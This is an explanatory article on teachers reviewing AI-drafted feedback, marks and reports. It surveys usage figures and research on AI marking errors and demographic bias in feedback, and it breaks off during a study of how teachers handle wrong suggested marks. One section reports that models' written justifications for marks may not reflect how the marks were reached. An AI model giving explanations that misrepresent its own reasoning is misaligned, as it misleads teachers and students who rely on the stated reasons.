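# Human review of AI-drafted feedback, reports and references in schools

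## What AI-drafted feedback is and where review comes in

AI-drafted feedback is text or a suggested mark about a student that a language model has produced and no member of staff has yet approved. Schools use these drafts for comments on classwork, marks, end-of-year reports, references and parts of special-needs paperwork. Under most official rules, a member of staff should check the draft before the student, the family or an outside body receives it. In England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2023) leaves final responsibility with teachers and their school or college. This check is called review before release, and the reviewer is the person who does it and approves the final wording. People in the field also speak of a "human in the loop" or, in classrooms, a "teacher in the loop", as in EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*.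 These phrases can describe anything from rewriting every line to just pressing "accept".

### What the model does

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. To get feedback, a teacher, or software acting for the teacher, gives the model a prompt containing the pupil's work, the mark scheme (the written criteria for the task, called a rubric in the US) and an instruction such as "give two strengths and one target, in words a 13-year-old will follow". The model then writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. Many current models first write out some working in which they compare the essay with the criteria. A suggested mark, such as "14 out of 20", is usually generated as text in the same way as the comments. Apart from its general training, the model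 has only the prompt to work from, so the draft can't take into account that the pupil joined the class in March, or that last week's target was paragraphing, unless someone includes that information.

The quality of AI-drafted feedback therefore depends a good deal on the criteria the AI is given. Jisc, the digital body for British universities and colleges, piloted AI marking tools in those institutions. Jisc's *The practicalities of keeping the human in the loop* (2026) found that vague or ambiguous criteria lead to confused, unhelpful feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), which describes a trial in a large undergraduate course, found that detailed rubrics helped the AI to judge accurately and helped teaching assistants to check its suggestions faster.

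### What schools draft this way

On a screen the drafts all look much alike. The consequences of a mistake are very different, and run roughly in this order, from mild to serious:

1. Formative comments, which help a student improve a piece of work and don't count towards a grade. A wrong one costs the student some misdirected effort, and the teacher can put it right next lesson.
2. Suggested marks. On a homework quiz the damage is small. A mark that feeds into a grade or a teaching group carries its error along with it, usually without the reasoning that would let anyone spot it.
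3. Report comments. Parents read these at home without the work in front of them, and the school keeps a copy.
4. References. A university, an employer or another school relies on the text when it makes a decision, and the student may never see it.
5. Special-needs documents. An error here can shape the help a child gets for a year or more. Teachers in England already draft targets for education, health and care plans with AI, according to Wespieser (2026), in *From novelty to normal*; these plans are the legal documents that set out a child's support.

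The order is rough because marks vary in importance. A mark that decides a qualification matters more than a routine report comment. The Department for Education has told schools in England to limit AI marking to "low-stakes" work such as quizzes and homework, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*.

### The path of one draft

Singapore's education ministry has built a tool called Markly, which geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use. Some secondary schools are also piloting it in English, history and social studies. For *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, Tushara (2026) watched it being used in Ghazali Abdul Wahab's English class at Canberra Secondary School. The lesson gives a fair picture of how a draft gets from the tool to students.

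Ghazali first marked three to five scripts in detail, and these went into Markly so that its comments would follow his style. The students' submissions, drafts of a social media post, went in next. A tool of this kind assembles the prompt itself, and a teacher may never see the exact instruction. Markly sorts its draft comments into content and language. The content comments identify what the student did well and suggest improvements, such as a more engaging introduction. The language comments flag errors in spelling, grammar, punctuation and sentence structure, and can explain the type of error.

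The next step is review, in which the teacher reads the draft against the student's work. The ministry's position is that teachers review, edit or reject the suggestions before students get any feedback. Approval is a separate, later step, in which the teacher decides to take responsibility for the text. Software often uses one button for both steps, so a teacher can approve a draft without reviewing it.

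After the feedback is released, the students revise and submit again. Ghazali's class was on its sixth draft two weeks after finishing the first. He estimates that marking six rounds by hand would take almost a whole term, while the process takes three weeks with AI. Six drafts from a class of thirty require 180 sets of comments. Markly writes them, but the ministry's rule requires a teacher to check every one, so the teacher still has to read them all, unless he or she stops checking.

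The last step is to correct whatever review has missed. In formative work this can be quick and informal. Chloe Loh, one of Ghazali's students, finds that the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, and that her teacher, who knows her weak spots, explains them in a way she understands. Once a formal score is out, correcting it needs a procedure. Massachusetts uses AI to score the essays in its state tests, the MCAS, and gives districts a period to query preliminary results. In mid-July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. The district's assistant superintendent raised one from zero to six out of seven. The state's testing contractor then investigated and rescored essays, and the state had resolved the problem by early August. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000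 essays had received wrong scores.

### Who sees the draft before it goes out

With Markly, AI drafts each item and a person approves it, which is the most cautious of three arrangements. The undergraduate trial also worked this way, with teaching assistants adopting or editing the AI's suggestions.

In another arrangement, the AI's work is released directly and a person checks only a sample of it. Massachusetts had a human score 10% of the essays as a check on the AI. If that sample was random, its 75,000 essays included about 140 of the 1,400 with bad scores. Yet the query the state describes came from a district, after preliminary results had gone out. A sample can show that scores are sound on average, but it does much less for a child whose essay isn't in it.

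The ratio alone is a poor guide to how much of the work a human has seen. No More Marking, an English company, has judges compare pieces of writing and decide which is better. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the company has used blended human and AI judgement on nearly half a million pieces, mostly from schools in England. Here too the split is 10% human and 90% AI, but the 10% is a share of judgements, and Eedi's *AI in Education #1* explains that this is enough for a human to see every piece twice. That implies roughly twenty judgements per piece. In Massachusetts, by contrast, nine in ten essays had no human scorer.

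Even so, a teacher who has compared two essays has not necessarily read the AI's feedback on them, and somebody still has to. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* describes how the company's tool also generates detailed reports for teachers and simplified versions for students.

Finally, AI can release feedback without a human reviewing it first. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a system for university programming students in which AI hints go straight to the student, who can call in an instructor if a hint doesn't help. This is fast, and the instructor is less likely to accept a poor hint than in routine approval, because they already know it didn't help the student. However, the system relies on students to notice bad hints, and a beginner may not notice one that is plausible but wrong. This arrangement is not available for marking regulated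 qualifications in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, confirms in its *Principles of AI use in marking* that using AI as the only means of deciding a mark breaks its rules.

"Review before release" describes only the arrangement in which a person approves each item. People use "human in the loop" for many other arrangements, including the hint system, where a human may get involved only after the student has acted on the advice, or not at all.

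### Formative, summative and the grade inside a comment

Teachers distinguish formative feedback, which helps a student improve while there is still time, from summative assessment, which is marking that counts towards a grade, qualification or other formal result. Summative assessment usually comes at the end of a unit, term or year. AI drafts do not fall neatly into either category, so schools cannot simply check formative drafts lightly and summative ones heavily.

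The same piece of work can often be used both for feedback and for reports or decisions about students. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* survey of December 2025 asked secondary school leaders in England how they used the results of summative tests in reading, writing and maths for 11- to 14-year-olds. Some 88% said they reported attainment to parents, and 87% used the results to help decide sets or streams, which group students by ability for teaching. Among English and maths teachers at schools with such tests, 93% said their departments also used the results to find gaps in understanding, and 76% to give students targeted feedback. A mark that a teacher accepted quickly because it was "only for feedback" can therefore be used a few weeks later to help decide a student's set.

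A comment can also reveal a grade without stating it. Suppose a history mark scheme puts "explains causes" in the middle band and "evaluates causes" in the top band. A student who has seen the mark scheme can tell which band the essay is in from a comment such as "you explain the causes clearly but do not yet evaluate them". AI drafts are prone to this because the mark scheme is in the prompt and its phrases are the obvious ones to reuse. Ghazali leaves Markly's grading feature off because he wants students to use the feedback and not dwell on how well or poorly they did, and he grades the finished work himself without AI. This removes the number, but the wording of a comment can still indicate the level, and a reviewer who checks only that the comment is polite and grammatical will miss it.

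### How many teachers do this

Surveys consistently show that most teachers in England and the United States now use AI for something. Their figures for marking and feedback differ, mainly because the survey questions were different. The table compares the Department for Education's survey, Wespieser's figures from the polling app Teacher Tapp, the National Education Union's *State of education*, and a Gallup poll published by the Walton Family Foundation (2025). The size and date of the Gallup sample come from Fortune (2025).

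| Survey | Who answered | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Education Union | Over 9,000 teacher members in English state schools, February 2026 | "What do you use AI for?": marking | 7% of teachers (10% secondary, 5% primary) |
| Department for Education | 494 primary and 497 secondary teachers in England, December 2025 | Tasks teachers had used generative AI for: "Assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback", as one option | 34% of secondary AI users, 8% of primary AI users |
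| Wespieser | About 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in England, November and December 2025 | Specific tasks teachers used AI for | 46% of AI users for marking, 39% for school reports |
| Walton Family Foundation | Over 2,000 US public school teachers, April 2025 | Uses of AI at least monthly: grading | 16% |

Two of the English surveys count only teachers who use AI, so their percentages need converting to shares of all teachers before they can be compared with the union's. The Department for Education's 34% becomes about 27% of all secondary teachers, and that still includes those who used AI to write a test or look for plagiarism. The 46% is out of line with the other figures and may well include teachers who used AI this way only once. Wespieser adds that this use "remains more limited in depth" and concludes that most AI use in schools is outside marking. For marking itself, the union's figure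 looks the most usable, although union members are not a random sample of teachers, even after reweighting to match the workforce. The union's figure for secondary teachers rose from 6% to 10% in a year.

In Wespieser's data, 55% of primary teachers used AI to write reports. An English family with a child in primary school is therefore much more likely to encounter AI drafting in the annual report than in marks, although public debate is mostly about marks.

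American findings are similar. In Gallup (2025), 60% of teachers said they had used AI tools for their work or teaching during the 2024–25 school year, but only 16% used them for grading, compared with 37% for lesson preparation. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) lists grading, feedback and analysing student work among the less common uses in a district where 94% of educators used AI in some capacity.

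International figures are older, with the OECD's survey data dating from 2024. About a third of teachers then used AI for work, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, or roughly one teacher in twelve. Euronews (2025) reports that 31% of AI users generated student feedback or messages to parents with it, but the figure combines the two uses, so the share for feedback alone can't be isolated. Use was much higher in Singapore, where three-quarters of teachers used AI. Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* puts the share using it for feedback or parent messages at 69%. That appears to be a share of AI users, which would make it about half of all teachers in the country.

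Many of these teachers have to work out for themselves what checking a draft involves. In early 2026, 58% of US public school teachers had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, according to Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) found that teachers passed on about 80% of AI comments unchanged, which could mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody was reading them. Careful reading takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use the tool. The first results of the British university and college pilot suggest that AI marking with proper oversight may save academics no time in the long run, as Times Higher Education reported in *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026).

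## What goes wrong in AI drafts about students

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* found that teachers passed on most AI comments unchanged, so an error in a draft can easily reach the student. Teachers also misread essays and disagree about marks, so the fair comparison is between AI and real teachers, and AI often does well in it.

### How AI compares with real teachers

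Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, had off-the-shelf models mark 32,534 student answers to mock GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Two qualified examiners had marked every answer independently. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when their marks are identical. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. In English, agreement was 0.65 between the two examiners and averaged 0.75 between the best model and the examiners. The figures were 0.84 and 0.86 in maths, and 0.69 and 0.74 in science.

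If each examiner's mark is a fair mark plus some random error, a steadier marker will agree with either examiner more than the examiners agree with each other, so this result doesn't mean that the models marked better than the examiners. All three researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers, and the English result is based on only eight questions. Still, anyone who thinks AI marks are too erratic for a mock exam has to explain why a second examiner's marks would be acceptable.

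*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared written feedback from OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants on 90 student answers from a university programming course. Three raters scored the feedback out of 10 without knowing who or what had written it. The AI averaged 8.50. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and only two beat the AI. Chen and colleagues also summarise a 2024 school study by Steiss and colleagues, which used 200 essays from US grades 6 to 12. In that study, 16 trained educators did modestly better on four of five measures than GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date.

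A good average can still include some very bad drafts, and they go wrong in several different ways.

### False statements about the work

Suppose a 12-year-old writes an essay about the Great Fire of London that contains no quotations, but the AI draft refers to "your well-chosen quotation from Samuel Pepys".

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, count three kinds of false statement: those that conflict with the student's work or the task, contradict something else in the feedback, or get facts about the world wrong. They had ten commercial models write feedback on university computing assignments, 200 pieces per model, and used an automated checker to look for all three. The checker flagged 0.5% of the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1% from GPT-4.1 and 19.5% from GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. At those rates, a class of thirty would get about six flagged pieces of feedback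 on every assignment from GPT-4.1 nano, and about one in every seven assignments from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The checker matched human labels only 81% of the time in tests, so it can't reliably establish a rate as low as 0.5%, but the gap between the best and worst models is too wide to dismiss for that reason. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but a cheap model inside a school product can still write much worse drafts than the chatbot a teacher tried at home.

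Some false statements are easy to spot. When *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) tested AI feedback on a university statistics exam, the feedback on a question about dog and cat ownership mentioned birds and fishes. The paper treats wrong explanations that sound convincing as a greater concern, because a student may learn them. False praise is a particular problem because students have a reason to query unfair criticism, but few query an answer marked right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research in which telling students that a wrong answer was right harmed them, since they found this kind of error harder to detect.

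School teachers notice errors. In a survey of secondary teachers for *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), 57% said the AI feedback was clear and actionable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading.

### Misapplied mark schemes

A biology mark scheme gives one mark for "less light reduces the rate of photosynthesis". A student writes "in the shade the plant makes its food more slowly". A teacher would probably give the mark, but a model that relies too heavily on the mark scheme's wording may not.

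*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project that included staff from the exam board AQA, describes this happening on a four-mark question. The model correctly credited two points but rejected two other correct phrases because they didn't match the mark scheme's wording, so it gave two out of four. The project used Qwen3-8B, a small model, which gave the same mark as the human marker 39% of the time on a Chinese set of short answers in history, geography and physics. Special training raised this to 43%.

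Larger models make mistakes too, especially when they have less information. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five leading models on 771 university physics exam questions without giving them reference solutions. On average, their marks were off by 20% to 25% of the marks available, or at least two marks on a ten-mark question. They were much better at ranking answers by quality. The GCSE models, which had the mark scheme in the prompt, did much better. The physics was also harder, so the mark scheme may not explain the whole difference.

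A model can rank essays well and still mark them all too harshly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation doesn't reveal this gap because it measures whether scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. Fox and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in GCSE English, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B marked most harshly and GPT-5.5 was close to neutral. If two teachers in a department use different tools, one class can look weaker than the other just because its tool marks more harshly.

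AI sometimes marks work in the same set by different standards. Teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* reported that the AI had used different point scales for different submissions, or taken off points for things the task didn't ask for. They often ignored or adjusted the scores and kept the comments.

### Different results for the same work

A language model can give the same essay different comments and a different mark when a teacher submits it twice with the same prompt, because these models usually choose each word partly at random. An essay might get 13 out of 20 on Monday and 15 on Thursday.

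In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had one model mark 435 exam scripts four times. Only 49.0% of the scripts got the same total every time. The pass or fail result was much more consistent, staying the same for 94.7% of scripts, but 23 students still passed on some runs and failed on others. The researchers attribute the high repeatability to the exam's explicit yes-or-no criteria. Marks would probably vary more for essays graded on overall impression.

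*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) separates agreement with a human expert from consistency between runs, and points out that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Averaging several runs therefore has limited benefit. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, averaging made scores more stable but no more accurate, so a harsh model was still harsh, and more consistently so.

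The model can also change without the teacher doing anything. In the same audit, upgrading a model from one version to the next shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, or 2.6 marks on a 20-mark essay. If a student's marks rise between autumn and spring, the cause may be a software update rather than better work.

### Too much help

A student expands 3(x + 4) = 21 as 3x + 4 = 21. A teacher might write "Look again at what the 3 multiplies". The AI draft reads "This should be 3x + 12 = 21, so x = 3". The AI's comment is correct and polite, but it leaves the student with nothing to work out.

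*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared AI and human help on maths and coding problems, among others. The AI revealed the full solution in 14.2% of its interventions, compared with 5.4% for humans. It narrowed the problem so far that the student was nearly at the solution in a further 45.1%, compared with 29.7% for humans. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) found that 29 of 222 pieces of AI feedback (13%) suggested the correct answer without stating it.

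AI drafts also tend to be long. In the teaching assistant comparison, the AI averaged 61 words per comment, while six of the nine assistants averaged under 30. The best assistant wrote slightly more than the AI, so length wasn't a fault in itself, but the wordiest assistant scored below the AI. Using a second AI to choose the best draft may make this worse. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models tended to overrate comprehensive feedback compared with the learners who had to use it.

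A student's next draft can improve without the student learning from this help. Chen and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 tenth-grade students learning English. Feedback from GPT-3.5 improved revised essays by 0.19 on Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. On a new essay the difference was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. In a 2025 trial with university programmers, almost all the benefits disappeared once the AI feedback stopped. Neither trial shows that over-helping was the cause, but a better second draft is weak evidence that a student can now do the work alone.

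### Missing knowledge of the student

Daniel's teacher has spent a month trying to get him to write more than three lines. When he hands in a full page, the AI drafts a comment listing eleven spelling mistakes. The list is accurate, but it is the wrong comment to send because it overlooks his progress.

Much of the evidence for this problem comes from students' and teachers' accounts. A university student quoted in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) said AI comments "sometimes miss the point of what I was trying to achieve", and another thought the model didn't have enough context on the course. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), a study in five schools, most students liked the detailed, individual comments. One teacher agreed that the feedback was tailored to the student's writing, but contrasted this with the personal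 knowledge human teachers draw on. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites a blind comparison in which students rejected over 40% of AI comments on their academic writing and under 20% of their instructors'.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the student, but the model may then respond more to that description and less to the essay.

### What changes when the prompt describes the student

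In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Four models wrote comments on every essay: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B.

The researchers first prompted the model to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages to help the student revise. They then ran the same essays again with one sentence added to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian labels with a White label, female with male, low achievement with high, and unmotivated with motivated. They compared the labels for English learners and students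 with a learning disability with the prompt that had no label.

For each label, the researchers identified the 20 words that most reliably distinguished its feedback from the comparison feedback, leaving out very common words and words tied to the essay topics. They then measured what share of the feedback these words made up. The last column of the table shows the average for the basic prompt plus the estimated effect of each label.

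| Label added | Some words that became more common | Some words that became rarer | Share of feedback made up of the 20 words, without and with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | spelling, correct, unclear | consider, potential, exploring | 10.6% → 13.0% |
| English learner | vocabulary, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, let's, simpler | argument, reasoning, analysis | 3.3% → 6.6% |
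| Black | great, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, reasoning | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian | culture, respect, polished | evidence, claim, vague | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | specific, explain, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | structure, clarity, nuanced | 5.8% → 10.1% |

When a student was labelled Black, GPT-4o produced "Your personal story is powerful!" When the label was White, the feedback more often discouraged the first person and asked for evidence from the article. Students labelled as high achievers got suggestions for counterarguments to explore, while those labelled as low achievers got spelling corrections. Tan and colleagues identify two recurring faults, too much praise and too little substantive criticism, and note that earlier research found both in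 human teachers' feedback to minority students.

Part of the increase in the last column comes from the method, because the researchers chose words that were distinctive of the labelled feedback and then counted them in that same feedback. The particular words and the size of the shifts are stronger evidence. The patterns for race and gender also depended heavily on the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both essay topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation. When the researchers supplied only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and no student received the feedback.

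Adjusting feedback to the student may sometimes be good teaching. Shorter, plainer comments could suit some students with a learning disability. Saying less about one student's argument than another's is harder to justify when their essays are identical.

### Gender cues inside the essay

Leaving out the label doesn't remove every cue. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, changed the gendered words in 600 student essays and kept the rest of the text the same. They changed male words to female ones in 300 essays, such as "he" to "she", and female words to male ones in the other 300. Gendered words made up less than 1% of the text.

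A second experiment kept the essays unchanged but varied the prompt, which identified the author as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school.

Six models wrote the feedback. The researchers turned each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. They measured the distance between the feedback for the two versions and compared it with the distances they got after shuffling the groups 5,000 times. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d.

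| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John compared with Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by a small to medium amount, while the reverse change had almost no effect. Three models responded to the author's stated identity, and Llama-3-8B did so very strongly.

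The researchers also sent 300 unaltered essays through again to see how much feedback varies when nothing has changed. The results differed from the shuffled baseline by at most 0.0003 on the distance scale, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 for the male-to-female changes. The paper reports two very large effect sizes for this check, which don't fit such small differences and look like a mistake.

A distance shows that two sets of feedback differ, but not that either is worse. Some of the difference may be harmless. For example, one swap changed "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls", and the feedback then repeated the new phrase, although the researchers argue that their test allows for quoted text. To see what had changed, they read samples of feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B and counted the words used. Female cues led to warmer, chattier comments with more exclamations. They also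 concluded that boys got more freedom to choose ("You could have used") and girls got more instructions ("Avoid overly complex sentences").

The evidence for that last conclusion is weak. GPT-4o mini's score for language that supports a student's autonomy was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so the student with no stated gender had the lowest score. The evidence that gender cues change feedback is much stronger than the evidence that they make girls' feedback more controlling. Researchers have also reported gender bias in AI-written reference letters.

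### Why one draft cannot reveal bias

A teacher reviews this comment on a girl's essay: "I love how much you care about this! Could you say more about how it felt?" The comment contains nothing false, fits the essay, and has a kind tone, so the teacher approves it.

Any bias here would be in the difference between this comment and the one the same essay would have got under a boy's name, and nobody has generated that second comment. Reading the rest of the class's feedback doesn't settle the matter, because the other students wrote different essays. A teacher who already tends to praise some students more and criticise them less is even less likely to notice the bias, because the draft will sound normal.

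To reveal the bias, a tester has to run the same essay through the same prompt, changing only the name or label. Each version needs several runs because the output varies even when the prompt is identical. The tester then counts something concrete, such as how many comments deal with the argument and how many with spelling. If the two versions differ no more than repeated runs of one version do, the test has found no bias.

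A teacher could catch a strong effect this way with a few essays, but weaker effects take far more. The word lists in *Marked Pedagogies* only became fairly stable at about 300 essays per condition, and the female label added roughly one marked word in every 170. A vendor or a large group of schools could run a test that size, but a single teacher can't be expected to. Removing names from the work is easy and worth doing, though it leaves the "he" and "she" inside the essay.

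### Stated reasons may not be the real ones

AI drafts often explain their marks, as in "14 out of 20, because the argument is clear but the evidence is thin." The explanation may not describe how the model reached 14. If the model wrote the mark first, the explanation can't have produced it, and the model has only added a justification that fits. Reasoning written before the mark can influence it, but isn't guaranteed to. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models' written reasoning misrepresented how they had reached an answer, even when the answer was correct.

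Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the scoring criteria inside the models. They studied 25 small models scoring answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. They made versions of good answers that were worse on only one criterion, such as grammar. They then compared a model's internal activity on the original and worsened versions, and found a pattern associated with that criterion. Finally, they added the pattern back while the model scored a worsened answer, to see whether the score would rise.

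Adding the matching pattern raised the score for most criteria, but adding the wrong pattern raised it almost as much. For example, boosting "vocabulary" helped an answer with bad grammar nearly as much as boosting "grammar" did. The matching pattern's advantage was only about 2% of the effect. Such a model could write separate, sensible remarks on grammar and vocabulary while basing the score on something closer to a general impression.

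These were raw models without the extra training that chatbots get, and most agreed only modestly with human markers, so the result may not hold for the tools schools use. Human markers also let a general impression influence their separate scores, which researchers call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* found the same effect when AI produced several sub-scores at once, and asking for each score separately halved it. It is still unclear whether AI is more prone to this effect than trained humans.

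A mark that matches a human's doesn't prove that the model followed the marking process. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), models asked only for a mark and a justification matched the human marker better than a system that took them through the marking step by step. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, models judged the quality of feedback, and some of the reasons they gave relied on evidence they hadn't been given.

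"The evidence is thin" is still useful to a reviewer as a claim about the essay, because the reviewer can check it by reading the essay. Even if the claim is true, the mark could be wrong, so the reviewer has to judge the mark separately.

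## What teachers do when they review AI drafts

Teachers usually release AI drafts unchanged. The most detailed figures come from Tutoria, a platform for giving feedback on short written answers within Moodle and Google Classroom. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* compared 1,349 of its drafts with the comments that 117 teachers sent. Some of the answers came from chemistry classes in Brazilian high schools. Others were about computing, including a set that higher-education instructors reviewed in a controlled experiment.

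A teacher using Tutoria reads the student's answer and tags it, or parts of it, as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The teacher then clicks a button, and a language model (GPT-4 in early versions, DeepSeek-V3 later) drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher can send the draft, edit it or replace it.

Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts, or 77.8%, unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds of theirs.

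The figure of 57 needs some caution because some of those teachers may be ordinary reviewers who had few drafts to review. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts each on average, but the spread was so wide (a standard deviation of 39.6) that at least one must have reviewed more than 140, and many others probably saw only a handful. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts in the long run still has almost an even chance of leaving three in a row unedited.

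### What teachers change

When teachers edit AI drafts, they mostly cut. The drafts they edited averaged 48 words before editing and 41 after, while the drafts they left alone averaged 42. The edited versions usually kept most of the original meaning.

Teachers also tended to cut explanation. The researchers sorted the drafts into types, counting exact duplicates once. "Corrective" feedback tells the student whether the answer is right, or gives the right answer, with little explanation. "High-information" feedback adds explanations, strategies or prompts. Of the drafts that teachers left unchanged, 58% were corrective. Of those they edited, 60% started out as high-information and 48% ended up that way. (One sentence in the paper's discussion has the first result the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

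AI drafts tend to be long and to help too much, so this cutting may often improve them, but it could also remove an explanation that a struggling student needed. The researchers didn't measure what students learned from either version.

Some teachers changed the verdict. One draft began "Congratulations! You were correct in stating that", and the teacher replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another teacher kept the statement that the answer was correct but added a warning about plagiarism. The model could not have inferred possible plagiarism from one answer.

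The researchers also tested whether a program could predict which drafts teachers would edit from the drafts' wording alone. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen edited draft a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best program scored 0.75 on drafts from teachers who were not in its training data, with an uncertainty range from 0.54 to 0.77. So something in the wording does prompt teachers to edit, but the low end of that range is close to chance. The program had no information about the student's answer, the teacher or how busy the teacher was, and those probably matter at least as much.

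Teachers seem more willing to overrule an AI's score than its comments, as the American secondary teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* were. One likely reason is that teachers can easily compare a score with the one they expected. A teacher who expected about 15 notices a 9 immediately, but has to go back to the essay to check a paragraph of feedback. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), which reports the same survey figures as *AI as a Teaching Partner*, adds that teachers were interested in using AI grading as a fast first pass, with a person adjusting the result.

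### What an unchanged draft can mean

A teacher may leave a draft unchanged because it is good, because they have 29 more to review, or because they never read it. Tutoria's logs look the same in all three cases. The paper warns against treating acceptance as agreement or trust.

The 78% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how carefully teachers reviewed Tutoria's drafts. By a rough calculation, if the drafts contained false statements at the rates that Qian and colleagues' checker flagged (0.5% to 19.5%, depending on the model), reviewers who caught every one would have corrected between 7 and 263 drafts. Teachers edited 299, typically to shorten them. They could have accepted the rest because the drafts were good or because they missed the errors.

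The figure is even harder to apply to other tools because teachers using Tutoria decided whether each answer was right before the model wrote anything. The model received that decision in its prompt, so a draft that praised a wrong answer contradicted a judgement the teacher had just made. Many other tools produce the comment and the mark before the teacher has looked at the work. Their drafts will probably contain more wrong verdicts, which would raise the editing rate, but the teacher will have less to compare them with, which would lower it. We therefore can't tell from Tutoria whether teachers using such tools would edit more or less.

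An earlier experiment with Tutoria had more favourable results. In *Empowering Instructors with AI*, Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested the platform with 65 higher-education instructors and reported that the instructors gave more detailed, personalised feedback in less time. The newer paper also cites this experiment as evidence that educators often forward AI feedback with little or no change. The two findings are consistent, since a teacher saves the most time on a draft that needs no work. But they aren't fully independent, because the newer dataset includes logs from earlier controlled studies of the same platform.

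### When the suggested mark is wrong

The simplest way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some, so that researchers know where they are. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist at Monash Business School, and her co-authors wanted to test the usual reassurance about AI, which she describes in the school's *AI blind spot* as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work".

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece an exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers also told some teachers, chosen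 at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

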